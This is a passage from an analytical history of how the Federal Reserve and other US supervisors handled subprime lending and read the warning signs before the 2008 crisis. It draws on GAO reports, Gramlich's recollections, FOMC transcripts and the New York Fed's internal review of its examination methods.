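The last of these reasons amounted to leaving the gap alone because it was so large. The argument had some merit, since a subsidiary with examiners in its offices might well have lost business to rivals without them. But the Federal Reserve's experience suggested that investigating was worthwhile. It had investigated the nonbank mortgage lenders in two of the six mergers. It found no evidence of illegal discrimination at one, but at the other it found pricing that seemed to cost minority borrowers more, and that lender eventually paid $4 million into a settlement fund. Both lenders were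 chosen because there was already some cause for suspicion, so the two cases are weak evidence of how common such problems were elsewhere.

GAO also explained that outsiders could not do the job because the mortgage data lenders published did not include the borrower's creditworthiness, the home's appraised value or the loan's terms. Lenders typically kept this information only in their loan files, where an examiner could read it.

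In its draft, GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve monitor these subsidiaries and consider re-evaluating its policy of not routinely examining them. GAO sent the draft to Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, for comment. The Federal Reserve disagreed in writing, saying that it had recently studied the question at length and that, although it had general legal authority to examine the subsidiaries, it lacked clear enforcement jurisdiction and legal responsibility for doing so routinely. GAO then narrowed its recommendation to monitoring the subsidiaries and considering examinations if their growth or conduct gave the Federal Reserve reason to.

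Even this had limited effect. According to GAO's later record of the recommendations, the Federal Reserve agreed to send the FTC and HUD its statistical analysis of the subsidiaries' lending, but repeated that the FTC was legally responsible for monitoring them. GAO eventually took the matter to Congress. National Mortgage News' *GAO Fed Needs More Anti Predatory Clout* reported that the auditors wanted a law giving the Federal Reserve clear authority to monitor, examine and act against these lenders.

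The failure here was an unusual case of missing data, because the Federal Reserve had the power to collect the data and knew it was missing. Glenn Loney, a senior official in its consumer division, told the commission that new governors would ask whether the Federal Reserve really didn't look at these companies, and would answer "Oh, I see" when staff explained why.

A supervisor can gradually lose sight of a business by keeping its practice the same while the business grows. The Federal Reserve's practice was the same in 2004 as in the early 1990s, but subprime lending had grown enormously, with its dollar volume rising more than fivefold between 2000 and 2004.

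### What Gramlich proposed

The Federal Reserve had another way to reach subprime lenders. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA) directed its board to prohibit unfair or deceptive mortgage practices, and the board's mortgage rules applied to every lender, including those it did not examine. The act also restricted very expensive loans, including by barring lenders from making them without regard to whether the borrower could repay.

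Officials had heard about abuses since the board's first hearings under the act, in 1997. In a joint report in 1998, the Federal Reserve and HUD suggested that securitisation would help to limit them, because lenders who sold their loans had to promise buyers that they had followed strict standards. This was wrong, because many of those promises later turned out to be false and securitisation let lenders pass on the consequences.

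The Federal Reserve Board held four more hearings in 2000, chaired by Gramlich, and then widened the definition of an expensive loan. Restrictions on such loans had applied when the interest rate was more than 10 percentage points above the rate on comparable government debt, or when fees exceeded 8% of the loan. The new rule lowered the interest rate threshold to 8 points for first mortgages and counted the cost of optional credit insurance as a fee. The board's economists expected the rule to raise the share of subprime first mortgages covered from 9% to 38%, but the restrictions ended up covering about 1% of subprime loans.

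Lenders had changed their terms to stay below the new limits. Some borrowers gained by paying lower rates, and most banks stopped selling credit insurance that borrowers had to buy in one lump sum. But the loans also escaped the restrictions, including the one on lending without regard to borrowers' ability to repay. The economists seem to have estimated how many of lenders' existing loans the new limits would cover, without allowing enough for how lenders would react.

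Gramlich also wanted the Federal Reserve to examine the lenders in holding companies, as GAO had suggested. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007 that he had raised the idea with Greenspan in about 2000. "He was opposed to it, so I didn't really pursue it," ProPublica quotes him as saying. Greenspan said he did not recall the conversation.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with Edward M. Gramlich* (2007) gives a fuller account. Board staff recorded it at his home on 8 August 2007, a few weeks before he died. Gramlich said that he and the Board's general counsel had got most of their proposals past Greenspan, even though consumer issues were not the chairman's favourites, and that the one exception was supervision of these subsidiaries.

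Two other officials gave the commission similar accounts. Sheila Bair, then at the Treasury, said Gramlich had made it clear to her that the Federal Reserve was not going to act. Sandra Braunstein, who became head of its consumer division, said he had told staff that Greenspan was not interested in more regulation. Both women were reporting what they had heard from Gramlich, so their accounts don't independently confirm what Greenspan said. The 1998 policy and the 1999 reply to GAO are better evidence, because they show that the Federal Reserve opposed routine examinations, whatever Greenspan and Gramlich said to each other.

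Gramlich did not see his proposal as the missed chance to prevent the crisis, though others sometimes have. In the interview he said that supervising bank affiliates might have done some good, "but they aren't the big problem", because independent lenders made more than half the loans and were basically beyond the Federal Reserve's legal authority. He thought senators who blamed the Federal Reserve for everything were off base.

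Gramlich may have been too generous to his old employer, the Federal Reserve. He was talking about examining lenders, but the Federal Reserve could write rules for lenders it did not examine. The FTC and the states would have had to enforce those rules against independent firms, but the rules would have been clear. Gramlich also said that it had never occurred to him to bring all the federal supervisors together with the states, though he had come close. In his 2000 speech he described a group of nine federal agencies that the Federal Reserve had convened to coordinate an attack on predatory lending. The group did not include the state agencies that licensed many of the independent lenders.

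Greenspan and Gramlich failed in different ways. If Gramlich's account is right, Greenspan knew about the abuses but thought regulation would do little good or some harm. Gramlich saw the problem clearly but dropped the matter when Greenspan opposed him.

### The Treasury's attempt at a lenders' code

In spring 2000, Housing Secretary Andrew Cuomo and Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers set up a task force on predatory lending. At hearings in five cities, it heard evidence of forged signatures, invented incomes, false appraisals and repeated refinancing that drained homeowners' savings. It recommended better disclosure, stronger enforcement and new legal protections. Gary Gensler, a Treasury official who worked on the report, told the commission that Congress had shown little interest in the proposals.

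Bair became an assistant secretary at the Treasury in 2001. While she was seeking confirmation, Senator Paul Sarbanes told her about rising foreclosures in Baltimore and asked her to read the task force's report. He had introduced a bill, but the mortgage industry and many in Congress opposed it, and Gramlich had told her not to expect much from the Federal Reserve. So she tried to get lenders to adopt a voluntary code. Under it, lenders would stop making loans that stripped owners of their home equity, and would let borrowers avoid penalties for early repayment by accepting a higher interest rate.

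Bair and Gramlich approached several lenders about the code, and some seemed willing to sign. The Wall Street firms that bought and securitised the loans objected, Bair recalled, because they feared legal liability if they broke it, and the effort failed.

Bair saw a danger but had no power to impose her remedy. If a Wall Street firm objected because it feared being held to a promise that its loans met the code's modest standards, it presumably doubted that they would. Its supervisor could have asked why, whether or not the code was adopted.

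Bair later argued that bad loans by nonbank lenders had taken business from banks and thrifts and pushed them to lower their own standards. She thought simple early rules for all lenders, such as a requirement to document income, could have done a lot to stop this. She was speaking with hindsight, but her argument helps explain how the problem spread from nonbank lenders to banks and thrifts.

### The states and the FBI

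Some states acted without waiting for the federal government. North Carolina passed a law in 1999 that banned penalties for early repayment, lump-sum credit insurance and repeated unnecessary refinancing on most home loans. Gramlich reported that by April 2000 eight other states were using it as a model for their own bills.

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, raised the alarm mainly by bringing cases. In October 2002 the subprime lender Household agreed to pay up to $484 million to settle claims that it had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. In January 2006 Ameriquest, another large subprime lender, agreed to pay $325 million to settle similar claims. The cases made detailed allegations about loans public during the boom.

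In January 2004 the Comptroller of the Currency issued rules that exempted national banks from many state lending laws, over the objections of attorneys general. Its officials argued that national banks needed uniform rules and that the worst abuses happened elsewhere, treating a known danger as small in the firms they oversaw. Their claim about abuses had some merit because independent firms did much of the subprime lending, but the rules also applied to the mortgage subsidiaries of national banks.

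In September 2004, Chris Swecker, who ran the FBI's criminal division, told reporters that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic and compared its possible impact to the savings and loan crisis, the wave of thrift failures in the 1980s. Mortgage fraud mainly hurts lenders and whoever buys their loans, whereas predatory lending mainly hurts borrowers. Swecker's audience therefore had more reason than most to treat his warning as a financial one.

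Banks must file a report with the government when they suspect a crime. The number of their reports about mortgage fraud rose every year:

| Fiscal year | Reports of suspected mortgage fraud |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 17,127 |
| 2005 | 21,994 |
| 2006 | 35,617 |
| 2007 | 46,717 |
| 2008 | 63,713 |

Some of this increase may reflect better detection, and some of the later reports probably concerned older loans whose problems came to light only after borrowers stopped paying. The count also misses fraud that nobody noticed or reported. Even so, the figure had doubled by 2006, when lenders were still making subprime loans in record amounts. Officials had the rising count and a senior FBI official's explanation of what it might mean, but they did not respond on the same scale.

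### The guidance of 2005 and 2006

By 2005 lenders were selling many loans that postponed the borrower's costs. With an interest-only mortgage, the borrower repays none of the debt in the early years. With a payment-option mortgage, the borrower may pay even less than the interest, and the lender adds the shortfall to the debt. The interest on a $300,000 loan at 7% is $1,750 a month, so a borrower who pays only $1,000 a month will owe more than $309,000 after a year.

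In 2005 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, held a special discussion of house prices. That year the Federal Reserve and other agencies also reviewed risky mortgage lending at six large mortgage companies. Examiners found rapid growth in risky loans and weaker checks on borrowers. In December the agencies published draft guidance for comment, and lenders objected that it would restrict credit. The agencies issued the final version on 29 September 2006, telling banks to verify incomes more carefully as risk increased and to avoid setting introductory payments so low that borrowers would face an extreme jump later.

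The guidance did not specifically address the most common subprime loans, whose rates were fixed for only the first two or three years. The agencies covered those in a separate statement on 28 June 2007, and binding rules took another year.

| Practice | First Federal Reserve guidance | Binding rule for costly loans, July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lending without proof of income | March 1999: keep documents on subprime borrowers | Verify the income and assets the lender relies on |
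| Low introductory rates | March 2004: disclose when they end | Consider whether the borrower can repay |
| Penalties for early repayment | March 2004: disclose them clearly | None if the payment can change in the first four years |

The dates for the guidance come from a chart that Greenspan later gave the commission as evidence that the Federal Reserve had been active. The chart supports that claim, but it also shows that officials had identified some of the main practices four to nine years before they prohibited them. By 2005 they had most of the relevant information and had drawn broadly the right conclusion from it, but they then acted slowly, through guidance that independent lenders could ignore.

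The Federal Reserve changed its policy on subsidiaries even more slowly. In July 2007 it joined other federal and state agencies in a pilot project to examine nonbank subprime lenders, which delighted Gramlich. In September 2009 it announced that it would supervise nonbank subsidiaries for compliance with consumer law, more than eleven years after it had formally decided not to.

### Greenspan's defence

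Greenspan answered his critics at a commission hearing on 7 April 2010. Greenspan (2010), in *Testimony of Alan Greenspan*, blamed the crisis on worldwide demand for securities based on subprime loans and argued that making the loans was not a significant cause. He described subprime lending as a small and useful market until 2003. Subprime loans made up less than 2.5% of home mortgages being serviced in 2000, almost 70% had fixed rates, and lenders had securitised fewer than half of new ones. Then, he said, large financial firms began buying and packaging the loans in bulk, and standards collapsed.

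This is a reasonable defence of his judgement in 2000, because the dangerous loans of 2006 were mostly of a different kind, which nobody who warned him in 2000 had described. It is weaker for the period from 2004 to January 2006, when he was still chairman and the market had already changed in the ways he described.

Greenspan also argued that the Federal Reserve had done its job. He listed its guidance and the 2000 hearings, said it had about 100 professional staff working on consumer affairs, and said he had voted for every consumer protection proposal that came before the board. That last claim is compatible with Gramlich's account that he dropped his proposal after Greenspan opposed it, since the proposal would then never have come to a vote.

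Greenspan did not think that whole classes of loan should be banned as unfair. A mortgage with an adjustable rate might suit one borrower and ruin another, and HOEPA did not define "unfair" or "deceptive". Gramlich had made much the same point in 2000, saying that officials were understandably reluctant to outlaw terms that usually helped borrowers. But the 2008 rule still allowed adjustable rates and required lenders to check borrowers' income and consider whether they could repay. Greenspan's example does not explain why that would have been a bad rule in 2001.

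His remaining argument was that the Federal Reserve was not an enforcement agency and that most subprime lenders were outside its reach. He was right about the independent firms, but his argument was weaker for subsidiaries of holding companies. In 2004 the Federal Reserve fined Citigroup $70 million over subprime lending at CitiFinancial, a nonbank affiliate. It had begun its review because Citigroup was buying another lender, and the fine showed that it could act once it had examined a subsidiary.

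Gramlich recalled Greenspan saying in the early 2000s, while the Federal Reserve was holding interest rates very low, that the low rates were doing some damage but that he did not know what. Gramlich thought the damage was in subprime mortgages. If his memory was accurate, Greenspan suspected that something was wrong but did not connect it to the complaints his own consumer division was hearing.

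### Harm to borrowers or a financial crisis

Greenspan told the commission that in 2000 he had seen egregious lending as a matter for ordinary bank supervision, not the precursor of a bubble. Hardly anyone told him otherwise at the time. Gramlich's speeches that year were about people losing their homes. Even in August 2007, when short-term debt markets seized up, Gramlich said of America's many bank supervisors that "the present system works", though he would have preferred a single one.

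A loan can harm the borrower without causing the lender a loss. Suppose a woman owes $40,000 on a house worth $100,000, and a lender persuades her to refinance three times, each time adding fees equal to 10% of her debt. She now owes about $53,000 and has received nothing for the extra $13,000. If she defaults, the lender can sell the house and recover the full debt. A supervisor who cared only about the lender's soundness would have no reason to object.

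Many of the abuses that Gramlich described in 2000 were of this sort. Most subprime loans then were refinancings, second mortgages or loans to consolidate other debts, so the borrowers often had equity for a lender to take. By 2006 the agencies were writing guidance about loans for the entire price of a home, which exposed whoever owned the loan to losses if the borrower could not afford it. If a buyer borrows the full $200,000 price of a house and it loses a fifth of its value, a default costs the lender at least $40,000.

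Subprime loans changed over several years, which made the older warnings more important than when they were first given. Officials had classified those warnings as a consumer protection matter, an area that had its own committee and staff at the Federal Reserve and that Greenspan was happy to leave largely to Gramlich. Nothing required anyone to reclassify the warnings when the loans changed.

Examiners trying to protect borrowers would have needed much of the same information as investors worried about their money, such as whether anyone had checked the borrower's income and whether the appraisal was honest. According to GAO, the loan files contained these details. Examiners who read the files at the 35 lenders in holding companies would have seen only part of the market and would not have learned who held the resulting securities. But they could have seen lending standards fall at some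 of the country's largest financial groups while the loans were new, before missed payments affected investors.

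## What the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts show

The evidence for what Gramlich told Greenspan about subprime lenders is mostly what people remembered years later. The evidence from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings is much better, because transcripts record nearly everything that was said and who said it. These are meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which consists of the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. The presidents all attend but take turns voting. The committee normally meets eight times a year, and the transcript of a long meeting runs to about 200 pages.

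The transcripts are valuable because the speakers did not know what would happen next. An official writing in 2009 could choose which old worries to mention, but a transcript also includes the reassurances and shows which subjects nobody raised. Because the Fed publishes the transcripts five years later, members can speak more freely than in public, though they know that people will eventually read their words.

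The transcripts also leave out private talks such as the one Gramlich remembered, the supervision staff's files on particular banks, and papers that members read beforehand but nobody mentioned in the meeting. A subject missing from a transcript probably played little part in the debate about interest rates, but somebody at the Federal Reserve may still have been studying it.

### Counting words and sorting topics

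Golub, Kaya and Reay searched the transcripts for evidence of concern about the financial system, and summarised the results on VoxEU. One measure was how often the terms CDO and CDS appeared. Both were rare from 2004 to 2006, while banks' CDO issuance was growing fast. Mentions jumped in 2007, when markets came under acute stress, and dropped in 2008, when members were busy with rescues.

Members surely knew more about CDOs in 2008 than in 2005, so the drop in 2008 shows that the count measures attention, not understanding. The count would also miss a member who used a different name for the same thing. The low numbers before 2007 are still useful evidence, because the researchers also read the discussions and found little sustained concern about these products under any name.

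The transcripts show that the Federal Open Market Committee paid little attention to its own recent history. In September 1998, after the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, Governor Laurence Meyer called it "an important episode for us to study" and admitted that reporters who phoned him knew more about the fund than he did. Between 1999 and 2006, members mentioned the fund twice, in passing. It was mentioned in 12 of 14,253 documents that the Federal Reserve published between 1998 and 2008.

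The division that supervised banks was nearly as absent. Its staff rarely attended the meetings, and the transcripts from 1996 to 2007 mention the division eight times, or about once in every twelve regular meetings.

Members relied instead on the Greenbook, the economic forecast that staff prepared for each meeting. Meyer jokingly called it the committee's thirteenth member. More than 60% of references to it in the 2005–2007 transcripts supported its analysis. Members may have thought the forecast was good, so this doesn't prove that they deferred to the staff. But the Greenbook mainly covered output, jobs and prices, so members who built their remarks around it had little occasion to ask who would bear the losses on a CDO.

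In *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2014) used a topic model on the transcripts from 2000 to 2008. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same passages. Researchers read each group to decide what it is about, and can then track how much of each meeting it takes up. Unlike counting chosen terms, this method does not require researchers to decide beforehand which subjects to look for.

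Researchers found that the language of macroeconomics, the study of the economy as a whole, dominated the meetings throughout. Members discussed housing, subprime lending and the securities made from mortgages as separate subjects and did not connect them. The researchers argued that macroeconomics acted as a frame, a set of ideas that people use to decide what events mean. Macroeconomists can easily treat a fall in housing as a fall in construction and household wealth, and so overlook the banks that have financed mortgage securities with short-term debt.

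One version of the study, summarised in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis*, stops at 2007 and finds that committee members showed surprisingly little recognition of a serious financial crisis as late as December of that year. The other version includes 2008 and extends this finding past the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

Topic models are better at showing what dominated a discussion than whether people connected its parts. They sort words, and people use different words for mortgages and for short-term bank funding even when explaining how one affects the other. The claim that nobody connected the two therefore rests mainly on the researchers' close reading, which can be checked against three meetings.

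### June 2005: a whole afternoon on house prices

On 29 June 2005, two months before Rajan's talk at Jackson Hole, the committee spent the first day of its meeting on housing. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005) list Greenspan, Gramlich, Geithner and Kohn as present.

Staff economists spoke first. Joshua Gallin of the Board's staff presented charts titled "Is Housing Overvalued?" The charts are among the exhibits in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*. Some staff thought prices might be as much as 20% too high. Others pointed out that homeowners' growing equity, the part of a home's value not owed to a lender, had supported mortgage quality.

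The second point was less reassuring than it sounded, because homeowners' equity depended on house prices. A family that owes $160,000 on a $200,000 house has $40,000 of equity, and a 20% fall in the price wipes it out. If prices were too high, the staff had overestimated how safe the mortgages were.

The Federal Reserve's *Material for Special Staff Presentations on Housing Valuations and Monetary Policy* showed pools of interest-only mortgages growing from 0.8% to 3.6% of home mortgages, and included a chart of who bore the credit risk. The committee therefore had information about both the new loans and the holders of the risk before the crisis.

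Janet Yellen, president of the San Francisco Fed, suggested that financial innovation might have made housing a more attractive asset for households, which would justify at least some of the rise in prices. Several members praised her remarks. Governor Susan Bies was more worried about the lenders. She said supervisors had not done "a sterling job" with practices on the fringes of the market, and that some risky practices of the past were returning. Governor Mark Olson expressed similar views. Michael Moskow, president of the Chicago Fed, said he found the information comforting.

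The next day Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, returned to the subject. House prices in cities such as Miami and Palm Beach had risen by 25% to 30% in a year, and he called the building and price increases in parts of Florida "clearly, in my view, unsustainable", according to the transcript quoted by Calculated Risk (2011), a blog about housing and finance. Salon's *Alan Greenspan's housing bubble coffee break* (2011) recounts that he also reported what his supervision staff thought, and that the meeting then moved on.

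Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, came closest to describing the mechanism of the later crisis. She wondered whether "newer, more intricate, and untested credit default instruments" might cause trouble throughout the system. But by the end of the second day even Bies was not overly concerned. She said banks' record profits and plentiful capital gave them a huge cushion.

Bies had identified the bad lending but took good earnings as evidence that it would not matter. That evidence was weak because good earnings can hide a tail risk, as Rajan would soon argue. Her argument about capital was better, since capital absorbs losses, but it assumed that the banks had valued their assets correctly.

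The New York Fed's confidential briefing for the same meeting, the *FRBNY Blackbook* (2005), contained a similar mistake. Staff wrote that "our benign assessment of the risks" was once again reflected in historically low market prices for risk. They treated the market's calm as support for their own, though investors might have been calm for the same bad reasons.

The published minutes, excerpted in *Federal Reserve on Housing (June Minutes)* (Calculated Risk, 2005), recorded that house prices were very high relative to incomes and rents, and listed innovation in mortgage finance among the influences supporting them. This fits the frame theory well, because members discussed new kinds of mortgage mostly as a reason prices had risen. Minehan was unusual in asking how new credit contracts might turn a fall in prices into something worse.

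Housing had begun to cool by 2006, and Ben Bernanke, who had replaced Greenspan as chairman that February, told the committee this was good. Beckner (2012), reporting on that year's transcripts, also quotes him acknowledging "potential nonlinearities" in housing and financial markets, meaning that a small fall might set off a disproportionately large one. He still thought inflation was the greater risk.

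### September 2007: the models lacked the financial channels

By 18 September 2007, short-term debt markets had been in trouble for over a month. William Dudley, who managed the Federal Reserve's market operations from New York, opened that day's meeting by asking how subprime losses of perhaps $100 billion to $200 billion had led to such broad distress.

His answer, in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 18, 2007*, began with highly rated securities tied to subprime loans. These had performed badly and were hard to value, so investors lost confidence in complicated securities generally, and the CDO market virtually closed. Buyers of short-term debt from SIVs and similar vehicles feared losses and refused to renew it. Many banks had promised to provide cash if that happened, so they expected large amounts of assets to return to their own books.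 Because they couldn't tell how much cash they would need, they stopped making loans to one another that lasted longer than a night.

Dudley, a senior official, linked mortgages, securities and banks in a briefing to his colleagues a year before Lehman failed. This is evidence against the strongest form of Fligstein and colleagues' claim, that the FOMC never connected these subjects.

But the forecast that David Stockton, the Board's research director, presented next took little account of the connection. He compared his work to a sausage factory and said that most of his models still treated the effects of finance on the economy in a rudimentary way, so "much of what has occurred doesn't even directly feed into our models".

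The staff worked around this by using their models' past errors. The models tended to predict too much spending in periods of financial stress, so the staff lowered the forecast by roughly the average past error and then adjusted particular items by judgement. This was sensible, but it could not capture a crisis that worked differently from earlier ones. The past episodes also included 1998–99, when financial turmoil had hardly affected spending. The staff estimated that financial stress would take about half a percentage point off economic growth in the second half of 2007 and again in 2008.

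The staff were predicting a very soft landing, with unemployment rising by a few tenths of a percentage point and house prices falling 5% over two years. Stockton warned that prices might fall further and faster, and said that such a soft landing would be "nearly unprecedented". He had told the committee plainly that its main forecasting tools were of little use for understanding what was happening.

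Stockton's briefing also complicates Golub and colleagues' point about Long-Term Capital Management. He began by reading out the staff's gloomy forecast from September 1998, then their cheerful one from March 1999, by which time the economy had turned out much stronger than expected. The staff did remember 1998, but as a time when they had been too pessimistic about growth. Stockton balanced this by recalling 1990 and 2000, when the staff had wrongly expected the economy to avoid a recession. Remembering a near miss is not enough, because people can take it as evidence that the system is strong.

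Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, asked how worried to be about the banks. He understood from a staff briefing he had read the night before that the five largest were well placed to absorb even more than they expected, and he cited a figure of $1 trillion. Dudley agreed that American banks were healthy and that nearly all should cope, but said nobody could be certain.

The effect on banks of taking back assets depended on whether the assets were sound. If banks needed $5 of capital for every $100 of assets, taking back $1 trillion of sound assets would require $50 billion of capital. If the assets were worth 10% less than the banks paid for them, the banks would also lose $100 billion. Dudley mentioned a similar danger, that banks might have to mark down loans they could not sell, but he expected the uncertainty to be a bigger problem than the losses.

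When Fisher asked about Europe, Dudley admitted that the size of the vehicles some banks sponsored, relative to their capital, had surprised officials. He would not say that officials had a clear view of that market. Here they knew they were missing data. Two deputy directors of the Board's supervision division, who might have known more about American banks, attended only the part of the meeting about stabilising money markets.

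### 16 September 2008: the day after Lehman

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008, and the committee met the next day. Bernanke arrived late. Geithner was away dealing with AIG, so the transcript lacks one of the best-informed participants. Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* reproduces the opening of the meeting, in which Bernanke asked members to give their views in a single round to save time.

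Dudley reported signs of severe strain. The committee's target interest rate for overnight loans between American banks was 2%, but overnight dollar loans in London cost 6.44%. The American rate had risen to 6% on Monday morning and fallen to almost zero by the end of the day, although the Federal Reserve had supplied $70 billion in two operations. Crane Data quotes him as saying that the failure had also made investors regard the debt of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs as much riskier than on Sunday.

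Stockton said, "I don't think we've seen a significant change in the basic outlook," and still expected growth to pick up very gradually over the next year. The committee left its interest rate at 2%. Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014) reports that Bernanke thought the earlier rate cuts were "looking pretty good". The government later calculated that output shrank at an annual rate of 8.3% in the last quarter of the year.

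Eric Rosengren, Minehan's successor in Boston, was much more worried. He doubted that unemployment would level off where the staff expected, and warned that firms would cut their debts "with a vengeance" to survive, in a passage that ForexLive reprints. He also called letting Lehman fail a calculated bet that would look much worse if investors ran from money market funds. They ran within days, according to WFSU (2014). Crane Data notes that officials had thought AIG was a bigger danger to those funds than Lehman.

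Readers disagree about Yellen's performance. ForexLive calls her out of touch for largely accepting the staff forecast. City A.M.'s *What Fed chair Yellen was saying the day after Lehman went bust* quotes her telling the same meeting that more consumers were falling behind on loans and that credit was shrinking, and joking about patients postponing plastic surgery. In Equitable Growth's *Janet Yellen Looks Extremely Good in the 2008 Federal Reserve FOMC Transcripts* (2014), the economist Brad DeLong, who read the whole year's transcripts, ranked Yellen and Rosengren far above their colleagues. Both views are possible because she saw the credit squeeze clearly over the year but at this meeting did not expect a collapse.

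The committee's decision has a respectable defence. The blog New Monetarism (2014) calculated that an interest-rate rule that Yellen favoured would have called for more than 4% in mid-September, given inflation and unemployment. Allowing for stress in the markets, 2% was reasonable. Members expected a shock about the size of the one in March, when Bear Stearns failed, and according to the blog they had no reason to expect anything else.

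The interest-rate decision is easier to defend than the committee's understanding. Members who had to predict the effects of Lehman's failure from the Bear Stearns case had no independent estimate of them. They knew which firms were in trouble, but not how losses at one would spread to the others. Bear Stearns was also a poor comparison, because the Federal Reserve had helped arrange its sale, while Lehman had gone bankrupt.

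### Why the committee was not more worried

Free-market ideology is one of several competing explanations, but Golub and colleagues give it little weight, because people who had worked with Greenspan described him as flexible and members held a variety of views. The committee's outlook also changed little in 2006, after Greenspan left. However, the transcripts are a poor place to look for the effects of his distrust of regulation, because the FOMC set interest rates and did not decide which lenders to examine. That distrust mattered in decisions that the Board made elsewhere, such as its refusal to examine the subprime lenders in holding companies.

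Capture by industry is harder to test. Golub and colleagues found no evidence of bribery or corruption, but they accept that officials may have absorbed the outlook of the firms they dealt with, which the economist Willem Buiter called cognitive capture. Bies's faith in bank profits could equally reflect cognitive capture or a supervisor taking audited accounts at face value. A transcript would not record the lunches and phone calls through which such influence works.

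There is direct evidence of the policy of cleaning up after bubbles. Bernanke and the economist Mark Gertler argued in 2001 that central banks can rarely identify a bubble in time, may do harm by bursting one, and can limit the damage afterwards. Greenspan took the same view, and Kohn relied on it in his reply to Rajan. The mild recession of 2001 seemed to confirm it.

The June 2005 session fits this explanation closely. Its subject was housing valuations and monetary policy, so the question was whether interest rates should respond to house prices. The committee ruled this out, according to minutes that the Los Angeles Times covered that July in *Fed Won't Target Housing Market*. A member who had already decided not to act on a bubble had less reason to find out how one might burst.

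The policy was defensible as a rule for interest rates, which are a crude tool for dealing with mortgages in Florida. But to clean up after a crisis, a central bank has to know in advance which firms will need help and what powers it will have. On 16 September 2008 Bernanke said that a government should ideally have a clear structure for rescuing important firms before a crisis begins, according to American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows*. The clean-up policy explains why the committee did not raise rates to stop the boom, but not why officials had not prepared for the clean-up.

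Golub and colleagues also blame the committee's routines. Members usually took turns speaking from prepared remarks for about five minutes each, and they were under pressure to agree on an interest rate. A member could raise an alarming possibility without anyone having to answer it. Publishing the transcripts may have made this worse, since people who expect to be quoted tend to prepare what they say.

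Routine can't be the full explanation, because in June 2005 the committee broke its routine and spent an afternoon on housing. Staff had charts on risky loans and on who bore the risk, and members had time to ask about them. The clean-up policy and the macroeconomic frame explain that afternoon better, since they shaped what members wanted to know. Routine better explains why no one then had the job of following up Minehan's question or Guynn's report from his supervision staff.

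### Understanding lost or never acquired

The committee recognised in stages how much it did not know. In September 2007 its staff told it that their models had gaps and that they had limited information about European banks. In March 2008 Rosengren welcomed having supervision staff at the table, and suggested that supervisors and interest-rate setters needed to understand each other's concerns better. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of June 24-25, 2008* lists a supervisory report on investment banks among the items discussed. By the end of October Geithner was forecasting a recession at least as bad as that of 1990–91. In December Bernanke said the law governing the Federal Reserve "did not exactly contemplate the situation", according to the political science site Good Authority.

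Members moved through these stages at different times. In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, DeLong names five people who broadly understood the situation in 2008: Dudley, Yellen, Rosengren, Kohn and Governor Frederic Mishkin. He thought most of the others did not. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his judgement fits the September meeting, where Rosengren and Stockton drew very different conclusions from the same news.

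DeLong also quotes Geithner in March 2008 as saying that it was very hard to judge whether the banking system as a whole had too little capital, and that feeding doubts about its basic strength was dangerous. An official who believes that doubts are dangerous may keep some to himself even in a closed meeting. Some officials may therefore have recognized the banks' weakness earlier than the transcripts show.

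The transcripts suggest that the committee lacked a good understanding of the new finance from the start, because its explanations tended to improve over time rather than worsen. Meyer admitted in 1998 that he knew less than the reporters, Minehan in 2005 could only wonder about untested instruments, and Dudley gave the clearest account in 2007, after the damage had begun. The Levy Institute's *Lending Blind* (2015) likewise concluded from the 2008 transcripts that the committee lacked a satisfactory understanding of shadow banking (lending outside regulated banks) and had not considered in advance what a serious crisis would involve.

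FOMC members seem never to have acquired a good understanding of the new finance, rather than to have had one and lost it. They learned something about it over these years, but the market grew much faster than their knowledge. Most of them were not examiners, however, and their staff specialized in forecasting. An examiner who knew a bank's loan book well in 1995 could still have lost track of its risks by 2005, and the committee mentioned the supervision division so rarely that it could easily have missed this.

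## What supervisors found when they reviewed their own failure

Bank examiners worked much closer to the banks than the interest-rate committee did, and they had a legal right to see the banks' records. If supervisors once understood the big banks and then lost that understanding, the evidence should be in the examiners' work. Several official bodies, including some of the supervisors themselves, investigated that work between 2008 and 2011.

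The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised the parent companies of Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, conducted the most candid investigation. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, what the bank's supervisors should learn from the crisis. Beim and Christopher McCurdy, a New York Fed official, led a small team that interviewed about two dozen people. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that the results were meant to stay secret. The versions that later became public are drafts, so the New York Fed may have corrected or softened some passages.

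### From loan files to risk controls

Beim and McCurdy described a change in examiners' methods over about twenty years. In the 1980s a team visited a bank roughly once a year and examined all of it. The examiners read a large sample of loan files, graded the doubtful loans and worked out whether the bank had set aside enough money for losses. They could then compare their own opinion of the bank's assets with the bank's. In 1991, after the wave of thrift failures, Congress required a full on-site examination of most banks every year.

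The visits continued, but supervisors changed what examiners did on them:

- 1995: The Federal Reserve told examiners to give each bank a separate rating for its risk management.
- 1996: It told them to concentrate on a bank's riskiest activities, and to test fewer transactions where the bank's controls looked sound.
- 1997 and 1999: It adapted this risk-focused supervision to the largest banks, with a plan for each bank and monitoring throughout the year.
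- 1998: New international rules took effect that let banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses.
- 2004: It announced a new rating system for holding companies that gave risk management more weight.

Supervisors had a good reason for the change. As Rajan said in 2005, a big bank's trading positions changed too fast for anyone to check them one by one.

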